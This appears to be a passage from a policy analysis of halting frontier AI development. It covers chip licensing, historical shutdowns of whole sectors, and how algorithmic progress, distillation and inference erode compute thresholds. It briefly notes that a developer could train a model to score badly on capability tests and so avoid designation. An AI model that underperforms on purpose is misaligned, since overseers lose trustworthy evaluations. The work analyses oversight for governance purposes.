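A license system gives whoever runs it more power than a shutdown law does. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government has to declare an incident and issue an order, which a company can challenge. With licenses, the government could stop a company by not answering its license requests, and the company would have to persuade a court to make officials act. A president could quietly use this against a critic, or the licensing authority could grant renewals only to companies that accepted unrelated demands.

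A law could reduce the danger by making renewal automatic unless the authority gave written reasons for refusing, and by letting a judge order the authority to sign. The chips would then keep running if officials couldn't agree about an emergency. If someone had to approve each renewal instead, the chips would shut down when officials hesitated, which would be safer in a real takeoff but far more disruptive at other times.

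Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of them. It also argues that chipmakers should probably not make the decisions, because they have commercial reasons to avoid refusing anyone. Shared control protects against theft and against a single corrupt official, but the numbers pull in opposite directions. Suppose there are nine regulators and a license needs six signatures. A thief has to steal six keys, but any four regulators can shut everything down by refusing to sign. If a license needs only three signatures, stopping the chips takes seven refusals, but a thief needs only three keys. For n regulators and a requirement of k signatures, the two numbers are

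k keys to steal, and n − k + 1 refusals to stop.

Raising k, the number of regulators who must approve a license, makes licenses harder to forge but reduces the number of refusals needed to stop the chips. A government mainly worried about a runaway AI would choose a high k, so that a few alarmed regulators could stop the chips, while one mainly worried about political abuse of the switch would choose a lower k and accept that it would be easier to defeat. If the regulators came from different countries, k would also determine which of them could stop the others.

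## When governments have stopped whole sectors within hours

Until chips carry licenses like these, a government that wanted to halt AI work across the whole industry would have to order people to stop, as governments have done in other sectors. In 2001 the United States grounded civilian flights within a few hours, and in 2011 Egypt took most of its networks off the internet in minutes. China's 2021 action against Bitcoin mining was slower, but it is the closest parallel to AI because it targeted buildings full of chips that use a lot of electricity.

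| | US airspace, 2001 | US banks, 1933 | Egypt's internet, 2011 | Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | US deepwater drilling, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hijacked planes | Bank runs | Mass protests | Coal use, carbon targets, financial risk | Oil-rig explosion |
| Legal basis | Existing aviation law | 1917 wartime law, then a new act after 3 days | 2003 telecoms law | Administrative orders | Existing offshore-leasing law |
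| Decision to order | Minutes | Under 2 days | Unknown | 4 weeks in Sichuan | About 1 day |
| Order to effect | 2.5 to 4.5 hours | Hours | Minutes | 2 days for listed sites in Sichuan | Weeks |
| Share stopped | Nearly all civilian flights | Nearly all banks | About 90% of networks, later nearly all | Nearly all by miners' own reports, probably less | About three-quarters of rigs off Louisiana |
| Duration | 2 days | 1 week | 5.5 days | Still banned, but mining resumed within months | 4.5 months, then a wait for permits |
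| What leaked | Military, police and medical flights | Local substitute money, some essential payments | One small provider, dial-up and satellite links | Hidden machines and machines moved abroad | Shallow-water drilling, existing wells, rigs moved abroad |

### Flights, banks and internet routes

On September 11, 2001, the second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 am. At 9:06, according to the aviation news service AIN (2007), New York's air traffic control center began stopping takeoffs in its area. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped them nationwide at 9:26. At 9:42, managers at the FAA's command center learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered all of the roughly 4,500 aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. According to most accounts, the last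 one landed by about 12:15 pm, though AIN reports an official time of 2:16 pm.

Congress had given the FAA control of the airspace decades earlier, so officials didn't have to look for legal authority. A plan for clearing the skies in a defense emergency had existed since 1971. The officials in charge probably didn't know about it, but they improvised nearly the same steps. They could do so because controllers routinely give pilots instructions and pilots follow them, and this instruction differed only in its content.

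A longer chain of command worked badly that same morning. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* describes the standing procedure for a hijacking. Controllers told their supervisors, who told managers all the way up to FAA headquarters, where a coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command center for a military escort. The command center would then seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. Officials at FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking of United 93 for almost half an hour before the plane crashed, but never asked the military for help with it. Sliney, by contrast, could reach every control center directly and didn't wait for permission.

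The bank closure of March 1933 was just as complete, although it involved some 18,000 banks. Depositors had been withdrawing cash for a month. Financial History (2023) describes how, on March 3, banks in most states were already closed or limiting withdrawals, but President Hoover refused to act without the public endorsement of his successor, Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt replied that he had no authority yet. He took office on March 4 and closed every bank in the country early on March 6, before they would have opened for the week.

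Roosevelt closed the banks under part of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had written for wartime. On March 9 Congress retroactively approved the closure in the Emergency Banking Act, which it passed in a single day. Silber, in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, credits that act with most of the holiday's success. Roosevelt used it to push the Federal Reserve into guaranteeing, in effect, all deposits in the banks that reopened. When the first banks reopened on March 13, depositors lined up to return their cash. Two days later, Silber notes, the New York Stock Exchange had its largest one-day percentage gain ever.

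The bank closure worked partly because most bankers wanted it. A bank facing a run loses nothing by closing on the same day as its rivals. Officials also used the week to sort sound banks from unsound ones, and several thousand banks stayed shut when the rest reopened. An AI halt would need a similar test for restarting, but there is no agreed way to examine a model as a bank examiner examines a balance sheet.

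Egypt's government cut internet connections on the third night after mass protests began. LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) quotes the monitoring company Renesys, which saw about 3,500 routes to Egyptian networks disappear almost simultaneously at 12:34 a.m. local time on January 28. A route is an announcement that other networks use to direct traffic to a particular network, and a provider can withdraw its own routes with a few typed commands. Renesys later found that the providers had gone offline one after another over about 15 minutes, as if each had received a phone call.

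The Egyptian government needed only a few calls to cut the country off from the internet because four large providers carried most of the traffic. Jim Cowie of Renesys reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) that every business, bank, school and government office relying on those providers lost its connection. The providers needed licenses to operate, and Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

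One smaller provider, Noor, stayed up. According to *Egypt has left the internet* (Schneider, 2011), it was one of four providers that connected the Egyptian stock exchange. In *Connectivity status for Egypt*, Eubanks (2011) told other network engineers that Noor and the exchange's website had also gone offline on January 31. Some Egyptians still got online by satellite or by dialing modems in other countries. Cowie confirmed that service began returning on the morning of February 2, about five and a half days after the cut. The protests had grown during the shutdown, and the OECD put its direct cost at $90 million or more.

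### Bitcoin mining in China

A Bitcoin mining machine only guesses numbers. About every ten minutes, the network pays a fixed reward to whoever guesses right, so a miner's income depends on its share of all the guesses. Anyone can estimate the total number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, from public data, so China's crackdown on mining is probably the best-measured shutdown of computing power so far.

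China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to about 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). On May 21, a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He met about financial stability and called for officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", a phrase that takes up part of one sentence in the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021). Concern about coal also prompted the crackdown. Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) reports that the authorities blamed bitcoin mining for a surge in illegal and dangerous coal extraction.

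The provinces then acted one by one. Sichuan issued its order on Friday, June 18 (translated in full in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*). Local governments had until Sunday to close 26 companies that the state electricity company had identified as likely miners. Electricity suppliers had to check their other customers, cut off any miners at once and report by June 25. A provincial agency would track electricity use and report every day, according to Ye and Feng's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Within about a day, three of the world's five largest mining pools, which combine many miners' machines, had lost 10 to 22 percent of their hashrate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021).

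The formal national rule barring power companies from supplying miners came only on September 24, three months after the shutdown, as Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports.

How far computing power fell depends on the averaging period. Rauchs's October update, *Geographic shift*, gives a worldwide drop of 38 percent in June. A seven-day average fell by about half between mid-May and early July. The lowest single day was June 27, at 57 exahashes (57 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That is about 70 percent below the level the centre considers an almost full recovery. Single-day figures are unreliable because finding the right number is partly luck. A fall of about half best matches China's earlier share, which suggests that nearly all the Chinese machines stopped, at least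 briefly.

The shutdown took 37 days from the committee's statement, even though Sichuan's order gave its listed sites only two days. If AI research were running at ten times its earlier pace, 37 days would allow a year of ordinary progress. Most of the delay came before the provincial orders, while officials turned a phrase in a communiqué into instructions that a power company could follow.

The worldwide hashrate took about six months to recover. It was back near its earlier level by December 21 and reached a record 248 exahashes per second in February 2022.

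| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | Under 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The 2026 figures come from Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, which uses different data from the Cambridge figures in the other columns.

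Many of the machines moved abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and Kazakh operators swamped with calls from owners who wanted space. The August shares exaggerate the movement, because every other country's share rose when China's machines stopped. But the US hashrate itself grew from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January. Some of that growth was new equipment, which the data don't separate from machines that came from China.

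Bitcoin's fixed reward helped to pay for the recovery. As *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains, a ban in one country leaves the total reward unchanged, so everyone else earns more. With 38 percent of the hashrate gone, each remaining machine's expected share rose by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6.

A halt in one country would make customers elsewhere willing to pay more for chips, even though AI developers have no fixed reward to divide. The stopped developer might be the most eager of those customers.

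The ban held inside China for two months at most. Miners reported no activity in July and August, then 30 exahashes per second in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. They think many miners never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. If so, the zero in the table reflects miners who hid as well as miners who switched off.

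Bitcoin miners still operate in China even though the government has kept its ban. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) attributes the comeback to higher bitcoin prices and cheap electricity, including power that remote Xinjiang cannot send elsewhere. Some local governments had also overbuilt data centers and had capacity to spare. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, China had about 115 exahashes per second of Bitcoin computing power. This is more than before the ban, when it can't have had much more than 90, or 46 percent of the worldwide level at the time. However, newer machines need far less electricity for the same work.

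A frontier AI cluster would be much harder to move than mining machines. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, works alone and needs little more than a power socket and a slow internet connection. Chinese miners were also used to moving, since each year they trucked machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season's cheap hydropower. During 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent. One of Nvidia's current AI racks weighs well over a tonne, depends on liquid cooling and performs best when wired to thousands of other chips. A developer could not truck 100,000 such chips to Kazakhstan and resume training within a month. Small groups of chips running copies of a trained model would be easier to move or hide.

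Banned AI research could also be easier to hide than cryptocurrency mining in one respect. China's national notice prohibited mining under the guise of running a data center, according to China Justice Observer. An AI developer could run banned research in a real AI data center, since it would use the same chips as permitted work.

### The drilling ban that a judge blocked

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an oil spill. On May 28, 38 days later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months. About 33 deepwater rigs had been operating before the spill, according to Offshore's *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo*.

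Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On June 22, a federal judge in New Orleans prohibited the government from enforcing the suspension (Feldman 2010, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al.*). He accepted that the law allowed suspensions but found that the department had not explained why one accident meant that every rig in more than 500 feet of water was dangerous. On July 8, an appeals court refused to reinstate the suspension, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010), which had filed a brief against it.

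Salazar issued a new suspension on July 12 with a longer justification and much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt for getting around his order. The appeals court disagreed because the injunction had covered only the May suspension, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012). Southwick (2013) wrote the court's final opinion almost three years after the dispute began.

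For 20 days, no valid ban existed. Drilling didn't restart, because few companies would spend millions of dollars returning to a well that the government might close again within weeks. The appeals court refused to reinstate the ban partly because the department hadn't shown that anyone was likely to drill in the meantime. An AI developer could resume within hours of a favorable ruling, so a 20-day gap in a ban on AI development would matter far more.

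The number of rigs working in federal waters off Louisiana fell from about 42 to as few as 11, according to the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Louisiana Outer Continental Shelf Rig Count Hits Post-Moratorium High*. The government lifted the drilling ban on October 12, 2010, but issued no new permits until February 2011. The count averaged about 27 in 2011 and did not pass its old level until 2012, according to the department's *Louisiana OCS Rig Count at 43*. Some rigs left for Egypt, Brazil and West Africa. The Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect* lists ten departures, but the institute opposed the ban, as did the senator whose list it used.

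The drilling shutdown was the slowest of the five, and its industry took the longest to recover. The slow recovery was largely because drillers had to wait for officials to issue permits before resuming, whereas a cryptocurrency miner in Xinjiang only has to find electricity.

### Checking AI data centers against the fast cases

In each of the fast cases, the government needed to contact very few people. In 2001, about 20 regional control centers could reach thousands of pilots. In 1933, the order went out through the Federal Reserve Banks and state regulators, and newspapers and radio carried it to everyone else. Reaching most of the frontier computing power in the United States would also take few contacts, because perhaps a dozen American developers and cloud companies control it. That is closer to Egypt's four providers than to 18,000 banks. Smaller cloud companies would take longer to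 reach, and a government would first need a list of them. Sichuan could close 26 sites in a weekend because the power company had already listed them.

AI has no equivalent of the radio that air traffic controllers use to reach pilots. In June 2026, federal officials used phone calls and a letter, and they were dealing with only two models from one company. Grid operators have a channel for emergency orders to large electricity customers, but a data center can comply by switching to its own generators and keep running. A permanent line would be cheap to set up. Every large site could name a duty officer who can stop the machines, and a government office could call at a random hour each month to check that someone answers.

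In the fast cases, everyone also knew what counted as "stopped" and how to stop safely. Planes had to land, which is why clearing the sky took hours. Drillers had to secure their wells before leaving them. Chips are easier to stop than either, because they can halt in seconds and the work survives in saved files. Ethan Vera of the Bitcoin mining company Luxor, whom Philpot quotes, says that miners "can power down in an instant" but that AI sites can't yet. He is talking about helping the grid when supply is tight, and AI sites can't do this mostly because their customers expect uninterrupted service. A lab could stop its own research without interrupting customers, but officials would need to decide which services to exempt before issuing an order that covered all AI computing.

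Getting people to obey is harder. Pilots follow controllers' instructions every day, and Egypt's internet providers would have risked their licenses by refusing. In its notice, Sichuan told local officials to be more aware of their "political stance", which in China is a warning about their careers. On-call engineers at AI companies stop jobs when a colleague tells them to or an alarm goes off, but they have never taken such an order from a government. Many would probably call a lawyer first. Regular drills would help, as would a law protecting staff from being fired or sued for obeying.

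The government already had legal authority to act in the American airspace and Egyptian cases, while in 1933 Congress supplied it after three days. The bank closure shows that a legislature can confirm an emergency order almost at once, which is encouraging for a government with a weak statute. But every member's constituents could see the banking crisis, and Congress had a finished bill to vote on. In a takeoff, the evidence might consist of one company's internal research metrics. The drilling case is a better guide to what would happen in court. A judge could ask, as Feldman did, why trouble at one company justified closing all the others, and officials would need a stronger justification than Salazar gave in May.

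Operators in the fast cases also had little to gain from defiance, which may matter more than any of these other conditions. Airlines wanted their planes on the ground, and American and United had begun recalling theirs before the national order. Bankers wanted the runs to end. Miners and drillers, by contrast, lost money every day they stayed shut, and they hid, moved or sued. An AI developer close to a decisive lead would gain even more by defying an order. It would be more willing to stop if it knew its competitors were stopping the same day. This is an argument for closing the whole sector at once, as Roosevelt did with the banks, even though a narrow order is easier to defend in court.

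None of the fast stops lasted much more than a week. They are good precedents for a halt long enough to inspect a few models or reconvene a legislature, but not for one that must last until scientists solve a safety problem. The two longer bans are the relevant evidence for a longer halt, and people evaded both.

### Stops that failed or never happened

These five cases are a poor sample for estimating how often such orders work, because people remember dramatic successes. Four of the five stopped most of their sector on the government's first attempt, and a court blocked the fifth. Suppose that people remember every success but only one failure in five. Then the one remembered failure stands for five real ones, and the success rate is

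4 / (4 + 5) ≈ 44 percent

instead of 80. The one-in-five figure is invented, but some forgotten failures are easy to find. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, and its hashrate rose by about 20 percent over the quarter. Philpot thinks the state itself does most of the mining there and may have expanded while closing private operations.

Orders that governments considered but never gave are even harder to count. In April 2019 China's main planning agency proposed putting Bitcoin mining on a list of industries to eliminate. It dropped the proposal before publishing the final list that autumn, and China took no action for another year and a half. Successful shutdowns can also be forgotten. FAA officials first said September 11 was the only time the United States had grounded all its civilian aircraft, then acknowledged at least three earlier groundings, all for defense exercises.

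Accounts of successful interventions also tend to count from too late a date. Roosevelt closed the banks within two days of taking office, but Michigan had closed its own on February 14, and the runs had spread from state to state while Hoover and Roosevelt each waited for the other. Counted from Michigan's closure, the national response took 20 days, slightly longer than the 18 days estimated earlier for an AI emergency.

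## How better algorithms weaken compute thresholds

In a long halt, officials would need a written rule separating the AI work that must stop from the computing that may continue. Most AI laws and proposals use a compute threshold for this. These thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, so a halt that depends on one gets weaker the longer it lasts.

### The thresholds in force

Lawmakers use training compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run, so a regulator can require an audit first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold spares the developers of smaller models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more direct, but someone has to train the model first, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such tests can miss dangers nobody has foreseen.

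The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Developers of models above either threshold have duties such as reporting serious incidents, but neither law forbids training such models.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds. Reaching California's line in a month therefore takes

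10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 96,000 chips,

or about 0.3 percent of the world's AI compute. The EU's line takes a tenth as many.

Epoch AI has listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, in a count that runs to about mid-2025. It put only two of them above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The largest training run it has estimated since then is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 130 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Developers rarely publish these numbers, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

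The number of models above each compute threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed the European Commission to raise the EU's threshold and ease the burden on local companies. The Commission can do this without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

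The threshold is low compared with the compute used for today's leading models, but a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is also much more capable now than it would have been when lawmakers chose the number in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved every eight months since the end of 2023, a model trained just below the threshold today is as capable as one that would have needed 23 times as much compute then. If efficiency has risen tenfold a year, the multiple is 1,000. Lawmakers therefore have to raise the threshold over time if they want to cover only the leading companies, or lower it if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

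### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes C₀ operations to train today and that better algorithms halve the requirement every h months. After t months, it takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

For a while the usual value of h was about eight months, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). According to Tadepalli's summary, the study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found slightly faster progress.

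Some newer estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency rises about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors strict limits on AI development, looked at how quickly later models reached a given capability with less compute. The 60-fold figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives some capability levels more weight than others. According to Epoch AI, the median across levels was 16-fold.

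| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted | 60-fold | 2 months |

All of these numbers are uncertain, because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used and a trend for one capability level may be based on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or more than 200 million. Ho also accepts that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given time, which could have made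 its estimate as much as nine times too high.

MIRI's kind of estimate is probably the most relevant to a legal threshold, because the law has to account for later developers reaching a known level of danger with less compute. They can use published methods and learn from the models that got there first, so their efficiency may improve faster than that of the developer at the frontier.

The next table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today falls over time, at the ordinary pace of progress and at ten times that pace.

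| Halving time at the ordinary pace | 3 months later, ordinary pace | 10 days later, ten times the pace | 3 months later, ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²¹ |

Ten days of very fast progress cut the compute needed to train the model by a quarter under the older estimate and by nearly half under Ho's new one. Even under the fastest estimate, a developer starting after those ten days would need about 31,000 H100s to train the model within a month. A cluster that size is hard to hide, so better algorithms do little to weaken a stop in its first days.

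Better algorithms greatly shorten the time a compute threshold stays effective. After three months of algorithmic progress at ten times the ordinary pace, the same training run would need about 7,100 chips at the slowest of the three rates, 300 at the middle one and 3 at the fastest. Inspectors could probably find 7,100 chips, but they might easily miss 300.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

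The figure of three chips is almost certainly too low, because much of the measured progress may not be available to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as its activation function or the method that adjusts its weights during training. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 in small models. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total reduction to a factor of less than 100.

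Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of the larger training runs of 2023, and estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer increased efficiency 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain. Including smaller improvements, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale, but it might have been only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations.

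Over those 11 years, a 3,360-fold gain means the compute requirement halved about every 11 months, and a 20-fold gain means it halved about every 30 months. The erosion formula assumes the same halving time at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the requirement falls more slowly as it gets smaller, and a group with a few hundred hidden chips gains less from better algorithms than a leading laboratory does.

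The exact multiples make this evidence look stronger than it is. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trend extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. The study also leaves out reasoning and most of the recent work on training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. The 2024 study tested for gains that grow with scale and concluded that they were negligible, but it used published results from many laboratories rather than controlled experiments.

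Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement helps only if a developer has enough training compute to use it. In that case, a strict limit on training runs would eventually stop capabilities from rising, however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. A lasting limit would give researchers a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, though nobody knows how many they would find.

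Efficiency gains also help the actors with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better algorithms let more people reach a given capability but also let the largest developers go further with what they have. The largest developers are therefore likely to encounter new dangers first, and everyone else follows later. If a smaller developer can afford only a hundredth as much training compute, it catches up after

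h × log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 × h months.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, it falls a hundredfold in about four and a half years. If it halves every 3.6 months, that takes two years. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, the delay shrinks to between two and a half and five months. A legal compute threshold would still be useful in a fast takeoff, because the first dangerous model should come from a developer whose training runs are well above it. A government would then have a few months before other developers could train a similar model below the threshold.

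### How a stop affects the search for better algorithms

A stop that takes away a lab's chips lasts longer because it also slows the lab's progress on algorithms. By the earlier calculation, a fully automated lab that loses nine-tenths of its chips could fall back to a tenth of its pace. If it had been running at ten times the ordinary pace, the compute requirement would then drop from 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁵ in three months, using Ho's estimate, instead of to 3.1 × 10²³. If the lab kept about a third of its pace, the requirement would drop to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

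A ban on large training runs does much less to slow the search for better algorithms. A developer could obey it and move all the chips from its canceled run to automated researchers and smaller experiments, which might even speed up the search.

The search for better algorithms may require large experiments, however. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and found that the biggest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation may look unimpressive in a small model and so never get a proper trial. In the mathematical model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

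These findings support a low limit on training runs more than a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The larger Transformer in the 2017 paper that introduced the design took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A laboratory limited to 10²⁵ operations per run could still do experiments several hundred thousand times as large. To substantially slow the search for better algorithms, a government would probably have to take away chips or set the limit much lower.

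### Reasoning and distillation

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, so it uses more compute on inference, the process of producing answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could match an ordinary model trained with nearly 10²⁶. The extra training that teaches it to reason may count toward a legal threshold, but the compute it uses when answering doesn't. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold laws, finds that none of them ties a duty to inference.

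Training compute has already become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite record pretraining, was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

Omitting inference matters even more in a takeoff, because a developer with a model that can do AI research can run thousands of copies for months without starting a training run above the threshold. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that such models could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. But a large group of automated researchers still needs a large cluster, which a government could notice if it watched data centers as well as training runs.

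Distillation is a cheaper way to stay below a threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a student of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need

0.03 × 3 × 10²⁶ = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just under the EU's line if regulators count only the student's training. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. Distillation also requires someone to have trained the teacher first. A threshold can still catch the first model with a dangerous ability, but it may miss the copies of that ability.

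Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1 percent of the amount used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair when a halt is defined only by a compute threshold, but too harsh when the threshold is used to identify developers that need watching.

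### Repairing the threshold

| Repair | Covers reasoning and distillation? | Weakness in a fast takeoff | Weakness in a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling threshold | No | Officials can't revise it fast enough | It covers more and more small training runs |
| Capability trigger | Yes | The dangerous model already exists | Tests miss some dangers |
| Developer-level trigger | Yes, at the companies it covers | Few, because officials know the leaders | It misses new and secret developers |
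| Cap on compute held | Yes | Officials must shut down running chips | Each permitted chip becomes more useful |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold. The panel would decide how far to lower it by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. This would work at the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress, when the threshold would have to halve every few months. At ten times the pace Ho estimates, it would have to halve every 11 days, and a panel is unlikely to meet and publish a rule that quickly. A legislature could write an automatic schedule into the law, but it would have to guess the halving time in advance.

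The alternative is to set the threshold low from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. Those four are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Miotti, and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Limits on a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not given | Not given |
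| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | License or monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰ operations a second |

The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a ban on training above 10²⁴ would cover it for two years if algorithms improve at Ho's ordinary rate, but for only about ten weeks if they improve ten times as fast. A low threshold also covers many harmless models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ operations in May 2025.

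A capability trigger avoids the erosion problem because it applies to what a model can do, however little compute went into it. The EU already has one, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities match those of models above that threshold. Ho notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. A developer that feared designation could also train its model to score badly. Timing is a bigger problem. Barnett's argument implies that by the time a test shows that a model can automate AI research, a government has to control inference as well as training, which is much harder.

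Developer-level triggers would apply to companies based on their revenue, research spending or total computing power. California already adds a revenue test, reserving its strictest duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. For the first weeks of a takeoff, this is probably the best of the four repairs, because a government could name the few companies capable of causing one and cover everything they run. But a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Over a longer halt, efficiency gains would also let smaller companies reach the dangerous capability.

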